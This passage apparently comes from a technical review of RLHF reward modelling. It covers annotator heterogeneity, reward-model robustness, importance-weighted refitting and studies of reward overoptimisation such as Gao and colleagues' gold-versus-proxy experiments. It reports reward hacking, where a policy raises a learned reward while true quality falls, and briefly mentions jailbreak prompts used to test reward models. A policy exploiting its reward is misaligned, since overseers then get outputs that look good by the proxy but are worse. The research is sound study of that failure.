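Clustering methods infer groups of annotators from their labels. Park and colleagues' algorithm fits a reward for each of K groups, places each annotator in the group whose reward best predicts that person's labels, and trains a separate policy for each group. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a version of it on the comparisons of Reddit summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Using GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they learned a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 annotators and sorted the annotators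 into two groups based on these lists. The two groups' reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out labels, compared with 52.1% for one model fitted to all the annotators.

These results are too weak to support clustering. All three models barely beat guessing, on a task where researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The paper reports no uncertainty estimates. Distinguishing the larger gain from chance would take about 16,000 test comparisons per model, and the smaller gain about 59,000. The evidence that the groups exist is also weak. In a run that represented each annotator as a list of eight numbers, the most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.80, but 21 random lists of that length would contain about one pair that similar. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary and did not train policies for the groups.

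### Partial pooling

A separate estimate for each person is noisy, while a single estimate for everybody ignores real differences. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two. The weight on a person's own estimate is

D/(D + V),

where D is the variance of the true values across people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate.

Suppose people's offsets on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23. Someone whose first five ratings average 20 points above the prediction gets a weight of 0.49 and a correction of 9.7 points. After 20 ratings with the same average, the weight is 0.79 and the correction is 15.8 points.

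Raj's method, PEBS, estimates an offset and slope for each rater and pulls them towards the average. On PRISM, it reduced prediction error by 8.6% (95% interval 7.6% to 9.4%) compared with using one conversion for everybody. Separate fits without pooling reduced it by 7.0%. When Raj fitted the corrections to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the error fell by 7.6%, so raters' habits seem fairly stable, at least within PRISM. The method still made predictions worse for 28% of raters. The risk is greatest for people with few ratings and unusual habits, because pooling moves their estimates furthest towards the average.

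The gain also depends on having numerical ratings. A formula forecast the gains on four rating datasets to within 0.2 percentage points. On MultiPref, where annotators chose between ordered categories, the same formula predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%.

### A distribution of rewards for each response

The team that proved the Borda result also proposed distributional preference learning, which needs no annotator identities. Its simpler version gives each response a mean reward m and a standard deviation s, and assumes that

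P(a beats b) = Φ((m_a − m_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variance represents disagreement between people or labelling criteria, so it need not shrink as data accumulate. A second version, called categorical, estimates a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. Both fit the distributions by maximum likelihood.

The team tested them on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not give the models the criterion used for each comparison. The reward models then scored pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

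| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a distribution made the first number worse until the team ranked answers by a low percentile, which penalises answers that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. The team reported no confidence intervals, and it tested the rewards only by ranking prepared answers, not by training a policy on them.

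The variance is also difficult to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons do not determine the common scale of m and s. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict a win rate of 76%, and so do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2. This rescaling leaves every percentile ranking unchanged. A worse ambiguity arises when a prompt has only one pair of responses, as is common. Only the sum s_a² + s_b² enters the formula, so comparing them cannot reveal which response annotators disagree about more, and a ranking by low percentiles depends on that.

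Their remedy is to add labels on single responses that record whether each is above a low threshold and above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If 69% place it above 0 and 50% above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Labels at two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation for every response, and Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge as both kinds of data grow.

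The experiments depart from this theory because the anchor labels come from an existing reward model or a language model acting as judge. A judge gives each response one score, which doesn't show whether people disagree. The fitted variance may partly measure how hard the judge's score is to predict.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. When they trained a Llama model of 3 billion parameters on about 8,000 MultiPref pairs, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry and 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model. Three versions with anchors reached 78.4% to 82.1%. On PPE-P, which uses people's votes between chatbots' answers, two of those versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. The main results have no confidence intervals. The models without anchors received none of the judge's labels, so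 some of the improvement may come simply from learning the judge's opinions.

### From predicted labels to trained policies

Fang and colleagues trained a policy with 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts and measured a gold reward on 500 others. The anchored reward models gave the best results, both in this training and in best-of-n, but they had extra labels, so the comparison among the other reward models is more informative. Fitting Bradley–Terry to majority votes gave 75.9% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for fitting it to the actual vote shares. But the policy trained on the majority-vote reward soon deteriorated, while the one trained on the vote-share reward held up better. Majority voting treats a 3-to-1 split as unanimous, which exaggerates the gaps between rewards, and accuracy doesn't measure the size of those gaps.

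Rezk and colleagues compared methods more systematically on Pref-LaMP, a benchmark for personalised preferences. According to Raj, they found that the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the accuracy of the resulting policy was only 0.08 to 0.31. At those correlations, a method that predicts labels better than another has a 54% to 66% chance of also giving the better policy, ignoring ties.

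PEBS shows that a method can reduce prediction error without changing the trained policy. Its offsets alone reduce the error by 7.5%, which is most of its total gain. But an offset adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a person's prompt, so it cancels out. The slopes do affect the policy, though multiplying a person's rewards by a slope has the same effect as dividing λ by it.

Raj does report a benefit in training. In a pre-registered PPO experiment, the policy trained on uncorrected rewards collapsed once its KL divergence reached 1, while the policy trained with PEBS did not. An AI judge scored the PEBS policy 2.16 higher, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Since the slopes affect training through λ, the natural control would be an uncorrected reward with a better-chosen penalty.

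A second experiment used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained models on the new labels with DPO. Accuracy for people outside the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points with a Mistral model (95% interval 12.0 to 13.8, over seven runs) and by 8.8 points in a single run with Llama. However, the corrections hardly ever change which of two responses scores higher for one person, so relabelling with the uncorrected reward should produce nearly the same labels. The improvement probably comes from replacing noisy human labels with a model's predictions.

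### Choosing comparisons and annotators together

Better labels may help more than better modelling of the existing ones. Under the reliability model, one comparison adds Fisher information

β_j²·p(1 − p)·ΔΔᵀ

about the reward weights, where p is the annotator's probability of choosing the first response and Δ is the difference between the two responses' features. An active method adds up this information over a batch and picks the batch with the largest determinant, a criterion called D-optimality that minimises the volume of the confidence region. Dual active learning, a recent method, applies it to pairs of responses and annotators jointly.

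In the earlier example, 10,000 comparisons left a standard error of 0.2 on the weight of a feature that hardly varied. Suppose the developer can buy 1,000 more labels on comparisons with near-even odds, and half the available annotators have β = 1 and half have β = 0.5. The new standard error depends on which comparisons the developer chooses and which annotators label them.

| Pairs | Random annotators | Reliable annotators only |
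|---|---|---|
| Same kind as before | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| One unit apart in the feature | 0.074 | 0.060 |

Here the choice of pairs matters much more than the choice of annotator, but the choice of annotator becomes more important when reliability varies by subject. Suppose one annotator has reliability β = 1 on medical questions and 0.3 on legal ones, and another has the reverse. Sending each question to the more reliable annotator for its subject yields 1.8 times as much information as assigning questions at random. An overall ranking of the two annotators could not achieve this gain.

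A less reliable annotator can be more informative. For a reward gap of 1, an annotator with β = 1 provides more information about the gap's size than one with β = 5, who almost always picks the better response. These calculations also need estimates of β and the rewards before the labels arrive, and early estimates may be poor. Choosing annotators for reliability also changes whose preferences the data represent, as the harsher ratings from PluriHarms' more consistent annotators suggested.

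### Why the uncertainty is hard to measure

Active choice complicates inference because earlier labels affect which data are collected next. Suppose a and b are equally good, and a developer collects one label, then three more only if a lost. Half the time, a wins the first label and its observed win rate is 100%. Otherwise its win rate averages 37.5%, so the overall average is 69%. A standard interval that treats the number of labels as fixed in advance would be wrong. Conversations create similar dependence when later prompts respond to earlier answers. Liu and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the first turn.

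The problem is worse when each person provides few labels. With 28 pairs per participant and 2,048 features, every method has to use other people's data to estimate one person's reward, and its intervals are valid only if its assumptions about how similar people are hold. Even with one shared reward, the training data in the PRISM test had only about 16 comparisons per parameter, whereas the theory behind the intervals assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow.

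When the likelihood is non-convex, the interval also describes uncertainty around the solution the algorithm found. Running the algorithm from several starting points can reveal other solutions that fit about equally well, but it cannot prove that none exist.

### New users, personal data and simulated groups

A new user has provided no labels, so a personal method must start from the population average or the user's characteristics. On PRISM, PEBS beat the population conversion from five ratings onwards, while separate fits needed about 20 ratings to match that conversion. At around three ratings, PEBS did worse than treating the person as average. Raj therefore recommends waiting for five ratings, but many users of an assistant may never rate that many responses.

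Using annotators' characteristics avoids the wait but requires sensitive data. The reliability model fitted to PRISM includes religion, ethnicity and marital status, so a developer who used it would weight people's judgements partly by their religion. PEBS uses none of these, but it requires an identifier that links a person's ratings over time. Adding noise to the labels can protect annotators but makes estimates less accurate. If software flipped a random quarter of all labels before storing them, no stored label would reveal an annotator's choice with certainty, but estimating a win rate near 50% with the same precision would take four times as many labels.

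Tests on simulated groups can make modelling differences between annotators look easier than it is. The helpfulness and harmlessness labels came from two explicit instructions, and PersonalLLM, the largest of the four datasets that Fang and colleagues used, has reward models in place of people. If two groups choose the longer answer 90% and 10% of the time, five labels are enough to place a person in the right group 99% of the time. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the accuracy with five labels is only 68%, and reaching 99% takes about 130 labels, roughly twice the median in Community Alignment.

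Researchers who tested a policy or a selection rule used reward models or AI judges to score the results. No one asked the annotators whether they preferred a personalised model's outputs.

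## Tests of reward models on data they were not trained on

Most of the tests in the last section used held-out labels from the same dataset as the training labels. Researchers can make the test harder by changing the prompts, the responses or the annotators, then counting how often the model still gives the better response the higher score.

### Translated and scrambled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed prompts and responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took an open reward model trained on the Reddit summary comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and used software to translate the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices are right.

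| Text translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Posts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced the reward model's accuracy about three times as much as translating the posts did. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely fell when the summaries were translated, from about 87% on the English text to 86%, even though its accuracy dropped.

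The team also inserted, deleted and replaced random words. With light scrambling of the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, but with heavy scrambling confidence collapsed too, and calibration ended up better than on ordinary text. This is not very reassuring, because a trained policy writes fluent text, and a reward model's confidence would not reveal a shift in that text if it drops only on gibberish. Even when the posts were completely random, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model's scores depended little on the posts.

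LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambling represents any real shift, and translation can change which summary is better. They also tried to use the level of the two rewards to detect unfamiliar text. Their score ranked a pair of translated summaries as less familiar than an English pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparisons don't determine the level of a reward, so there is little reason to expect this signal to work for another reward model.

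A change in tasks can be a bigger problem than a change in responses. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained models to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would succeed. When the training attempts came from one agent, the models ranked a successful attempt by an unfamiliar agent above a failed one about 80% of the time. Adding a second agent raised this to 84%, close to the 86% for familiar agents. On unfamiliar benchmarks, however, the models did no better than an untrained one. This probably differs from the result for translated posts because a new benchmark can change what counts as a good attempt, whereas translating a post doesn't change the task of summarising it. The labels in this study record success rather than anyone's preference, but the same explanation applies to both kinds of label.

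### What current benchmarks measure

RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, drew many of its prompts from existing evaluations. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Scores average about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

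The change of format may account for some of those 20 points, because picking one response out of four is harder than picking one out of two. One reward model that the team trained scored 83.7% on RewardBench and 68.5% on RewardBench 2. If a model's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and it beats one wrong answer 83.7% of the time, it will beat all three about 67% of the time. Another of their models fell from 78.5% to 60.0%, and the same calculation predicts 59%. The calculation is rough, because both benchmarks average over several kinds of task, but for these models the change of format could explain the entire fall, without any effect from unfamiliar data. For other developers' models, scores on the two benchmarks are less closely related, and Malik and colleagues suspect that some of those models had been tuned to the older one.

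RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness, and its safety section leaves out requests on which people disagree about what a model should do. *RMGAP* (2026) is closer to a test of differing tastes. It takes four responses in different styles and has a language model write prompts that ask for each style, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers. The reward model must prefer the response that fits the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, gets 68.0% on RMGAP, even though its format of choosing between two responses is easier. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can follow a stated preference, but real users often leave theirs unstated.

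Calibration is easier to repair. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on real users' interactions with chatbots, then used half of a benchmark to fit two numbers that convert score gaps into probabilities. On the other half, the calibration error was below 3%. This required labels from the new data, so it shows that a few such labels can do much to correct calibration, but not that a model stays calibrated after a shift without them.

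### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Developers use benchmarks to predict which reward model will produce the best policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues later tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks, including mathematics and coding, and found a correlation of 0.87 between performance and scores on their new benchmark.

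The team got different results when it ran PPO with 17 reward models on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the Tulu family, other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
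| Three trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark identifies the reward models that the team had sabotaged. Among the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's performance is −0.72. The team did not choose these models at random, so the exact figure means little, but the three reward models with the highest scores produced the three worst policies. Those reward models all started from Llama Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards.

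In the best-of-16 tests, the Llama-based reward models were the best at picking among the starting policy's own responses, so unfamiliarity with those responses does not explain their failure. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the results show that the policies trained with these reward models barely improved at any point, rather than improving and later deteriorating.

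Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders responses, but training also depends on how far apart their scores are. They measure this spread by reward variance, the variance of the reward over responses drawn from the current policy. If a reward model's scores differ mainly among responses the policy rarely produces, it can order every response correctly and still score all the likely ones nearly equally, which gives the policy little to learn from.

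They prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times larger. The result covers any reward one might track, including true utility. Because the variance depends on the policy, a reward model can suit one policy and not another. For best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, since only the ranking of the outputs matters.

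In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, after putting the rewards on a common scale. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only six reward models, so a 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.98. One of the six was a perfectly accurate model deliberately given low variance. Accuracy still matters in longer training, where the less accurate rewards stopped helping sooner. Variance alone is also not enough to choose a reward model, since random scores can have high variance.

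### Refitting the reward with importance weights

If training moves the policy away from the data, one remedy is to refit the reward model for the responses the policy now produces. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do this with the original labels in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Maximum likelihood finds the closest fit to the pairs in the data, so a reward model that can't represent the true utility exactly generally has a different best fit for the new policy's responses than for the old policy's. More labels on old responses therefore bring the estimate closer to the wrong target, which statisticians call inconsistency.

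Suppose a reward model can only score answers with a linear function of their length. Short, medium and long answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true utilities 0, 1 and −1, and the reference policy produces them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time. Most pairs of different answers compare a short one with a medium one, so with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels the fitted reward rises by 0.33 per unit of length. Training the policy on this reward with KL penalty weight λ = 0.2 changes the shares to 16%, 48% and 36%, and average true utility falls from 0.30 to 0.13. The reward that best fits pairs from this new policy would instead fall by 0.67 per unit of length.

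Importance weighting recovers the second fit from the old labels. It multiplies each comparison's term in the likelihood by

w = [π_new(y|x)·π_new(y'|x)] / [π_old(y|x)·π_old(y'|x)],

the factor by which the new policy is more likely to produce that pair. In the example, a comparison between a medium and a long answer counts 9.8 times, and one between a short and a medium answer 0.37 times. Averaged over the old pairs, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on new pairs, so the fitted slope becomes −0.67 without a single new label.

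The refitted reward is also accurate only near the data it was fitted to. Another round of training at λ = 0.2, with the penalty now measured from the latest policy, would make 90% of the answers short. Training on a corrected reward therefore has to proceed in small steps, with a refit after each.

The weights become unstable because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If a new policy makes each token 5% more likely, a response of 106 tokens becomes 176 times more likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 31,000. A few comparisons can then determine the whole fit. The paper's error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, so weights up to 100 require 10,000 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

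Ackermann and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. They compare the new policy with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new, which caps every weight at 10, and then raise the result to the power 0.001. This reduces the maximum weight to 1.002, while a pair that the new policy is 31,000 times less likely to produce than the old policy still gets a weight of 0.99. At these settings, the corrected fit is nearly the same as an unweighted one.

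In theory, the reward model needs refitting after every policy update. The team refits it once every 100,000 training samples, for two or three stages. More frequent refits gave worse final policies, perhaps because each refit also resets the network that PPO uses to predict future reward, which then needs time to recover. Three stages took 19% longer than ordinary PPO. The experiments used Reddit summaries and short chatbot requests. The table gives the share of prompts on which a gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

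| Task and model | DPO | PPO | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO. The gains over PPO are 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 on chat. Part of the 28-point gain comes from a poor baseline, since PPO did worse with the 2.8B model than with the 1B one. Only the first row is an average of several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model both as annotator and as judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

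These gains are probably real, but importance weighting may contribute little to them. At each refit, the method also starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single run with the smallest model, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the moving penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The moving penalty accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4 points are not much larger than the variation between runs, and the ablations don't include a refit with equal weights, which would isolate the effect of the weighting. Raising the weights to a power of 0.03 instead of 0.001, which lets them vary more, reduced the win rate from 74.3% to 72.2%. The argument for inconsistency stands, but these experiments provide little evidence on whether importance weights can correct it for long responses.

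The method also requires the probability of each labelled response under the original policy. A developer who uses an existing dataset of comparisons between other models' responses, such as PRISM, would often lack those probabilities.

### Fresh responses, fresh labels

Iterated RLHF avoids importance weights by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses, refitting the reward model and training the policy again. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in several such rounds, with DPO as the training step.

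An experiment by Razin and colleagues gives an idea of how much it helps to train a reward model on comparisons of the policy's own responses. They trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of response pairs that came from the policy they were about to train. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of various models' responses, and ArmoRM labelled every pair.

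| Share of pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

The reward model in the first row is 17.5 points less accurate on the policy's responses than on UltraFeedback. Much of this drop occurs because one small model's responses to a prompt tend to be alike and hard to rank. Even the reward model trained only on such pairs reaches just 66.0%. Unfamiliarity with the responses lowers accuracy by about 7 points on the policy's responses and 13 points on UltraFeedback's. Training on a half-and-half mixture recovers most of the 7 points and loses almost nothing on UltraFeedback, but it requires paying for new labels. The experiment covers only the policy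 before training, and an iterated method would have to repeat the process as the policy changes.

Sampling new responses without collecting new judgements of them seems to help much less. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten responses per prompt from the current policy, groups them by meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. It did worse than plain PPO in three of four comparisons. The labels favour the policy's most common kind of response, so they can't correct the policy when people dislike that kind of response.

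### Robust training and causal features

Distributionally robust versions of RLHF and DPO are designed for shifts that aren't known exactly in advance. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training data, they minimise the worst average loss over all datasets within some distance of it. In a common version, these datasets are reweightings of the existing comparisons. Suppose 10% of the prompts are medical, and one reward model errs on 5% of everyday pairs and 40% of medical ones, while another errs on 10% and 20%. On the original mix the first is better, with 8.5% errors against 11%. If half of all prompts become medical, the first has 22.5% errors and the second 15%. A robust method that allows for such a shift picks the second, although its error rate on the original mix is 2.5 percentage points higher. Like any reweighting, this doesn't help with subjects missing from the data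 or with users who disagree with the annotators.

Doubly robust preference optimisation combines a fitted model of preferences with importance weights. To estimate how often a new policy's responses beat a fixed alternative, it averages the model's predictions over those responses, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the labelled data. The estimate is consistent if either the model or the weights are right. In the length example, suppose the model predicts that long answers win 60% of the time, but they actually win 20%. Long answers make up 5% of the old data and have a weight of 7.1, so the correction is 0.05 × 7.1 × (−0.4), or −0.14, which exactly cancels the error in the new policy's predicted win rate. But the correction relies on the same kind of weights that can become very large for long responses, and flattening them to 1.002 would shrink it to about −0.02. Tests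 on short or simulated responses are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on ordinary chatbot answers.

A third approach tries to base the reward only on features that will still matter after the shift. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model's features into a "causal" part and a remainder that is meant to hold irrelevant properties such as length and flattery. The reward depends only on the causal part. A second network tries to predict preferences from the remainder, and training removes whatever helps it do so.

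Yang and colleagues trained reward models on two mathematics datasets and tested them on five others. They also trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tested them on four other dialogue datasets. These shifts are real, unlike those in most of the other studies. They report higher accuracy, better policies and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But the dialogue datasets differ from the training data in their prompts, responses and labelling methods, so an improvement can't be traced to any one of these differences.

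The argument for the method also has a gap. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, length predicts their choices. The training objective moves everything predictive out of the remainder and into the causal part, so it would move length there too. Nothing in the comparisons distinguishes a feature that annotators valued from one that was merely correlated with what they valued. Length also matters in itself to some people. It was the most common apparent reason for disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so calling it irrelevant assumes that one side of that disagreement is right.

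### When the people change

None of these experiments changes the people while keeping the prompts and responses fixed. The studies of reward variance and importance weighting used no human annotators, because a reward model or language model supplied all the labels. RMGAP's prompts express different tastes, but a language model wrote those prompts.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of this kind of shift. Suppose a reward model matches 75% of its annotators' labels, and a new group of users would reverse 20% of those labels, independently of the model's errors. The model will match the users' labels on 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%, of pairs. The ten-point fall looks like a failure to generalise, although the model predicts the annotators' labels as well as before. Only the missing check mentioned earlier, in which both groups label the same pairs, could distinguish a failure to generalise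 from disagreement between the groups.

A simulation can check whether discounting old comparisons, as in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, works when preferences drift the way the method assumes. Only repeated surveys can show how fast real preferences drift and whether they do so smoothly. Raj's test of earlier PRISM ratings against later ones used real people's ratings in time order, but it tracked how generously they scored within one study, not how their preferences change over a year of using an assistant.

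## Experiments on overoptimisation and its remedies

Theory shows that true utility can fall while the learned reward rises, but not how soon this happens in language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* provided the first evidence on text by training policies against one reward model under progressively weaker KL penalties and having people judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, quality rose and then fell, and under the strongest optimisation the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Measuring quality at each penalty strength takes many human comparisons, so repeating the experiment for dozens of reward models would be very expensive.

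### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the annotators with a large reward model. The experiment has five steps:

1. Take the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treat its score as the truth. This is the gold reward.
2. Sample pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts from a policy trained by imitation.
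3. Label 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as the winner, and hold out a tenth of them.
4. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on the other 90,000. They ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
5. Optimise against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO, and record the proxy and gold rewards as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Gold scores cost almost nothing, so the team could take as many measurements as it liked. It shifted all rewards so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. The models belong to the GPT-3 generation and are small by present standards. The study matters today mainly for its method, which most later studies copy, and for the shape of its curves.

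### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, a measures how much the gold reward gains from optimisation, and b how strongly the curve bends downwards.

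The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper lists a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with height b times that distance. Beyond the peak, the gold reward returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

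Invented constants illustrate how sensitive the peaks are to b. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1.25 at n ≈ 1,400. Reducing b by an eighth moves the peak to n ≈ 9,500 and raises the reward there to 1.43. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, reinforcement learning reaches its peak gold reward of 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20. Because b appears in an exponent in this case, the same proportional reduction doubles the divergence at the peak to 41 and raises the reward there to 2.24.

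In reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the proxy's size, while b fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so the peak came later and was higher for larger proxies. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be exactly right, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

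More data also helped, although a and b did not vary with the amount of data in a simple way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting more comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

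Changing the policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold reward, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty allowed a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but the gold reward depended only on the divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

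They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

As shown earlier, independent and normally distributed errors would never make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, a proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. (Heavy-tailed errors, discussed earlier, are another possible cause.)

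The curve for reinforcement learning also roughly predicts the gain from refitting the reward on new outputs. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up across rounds, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, but from nine to ten adds only 0.11·b·d. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

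### DPO and its relatives

DPO has no separate reward model, so a developer has no proxy score to compare with quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether quality still rises and then falls. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses widens, while IPO's is lowest at a fixed gap and SLiC's stops falling once the gap is large enough. They ran each method with seven penalty weights to produce a range of KL divergences. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

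Win rates rose and then fell under all three methods. With weak penalties, the models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then deteriorated. Larger models were more resistant to overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. A length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent the fall.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as Gao's. The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

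Rafailov and colleagues' explanation also connects overoptimisation to disagreement. Earlier examples showed that DPO can fit its comparisons and still favour a response nobody has judged, and conflicting votes make this easier. Suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ are equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain one vote for y₁ over y₂ and one for y₂ over y₁. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, even if the policy almost always returns y₃.

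### Replications with newer models

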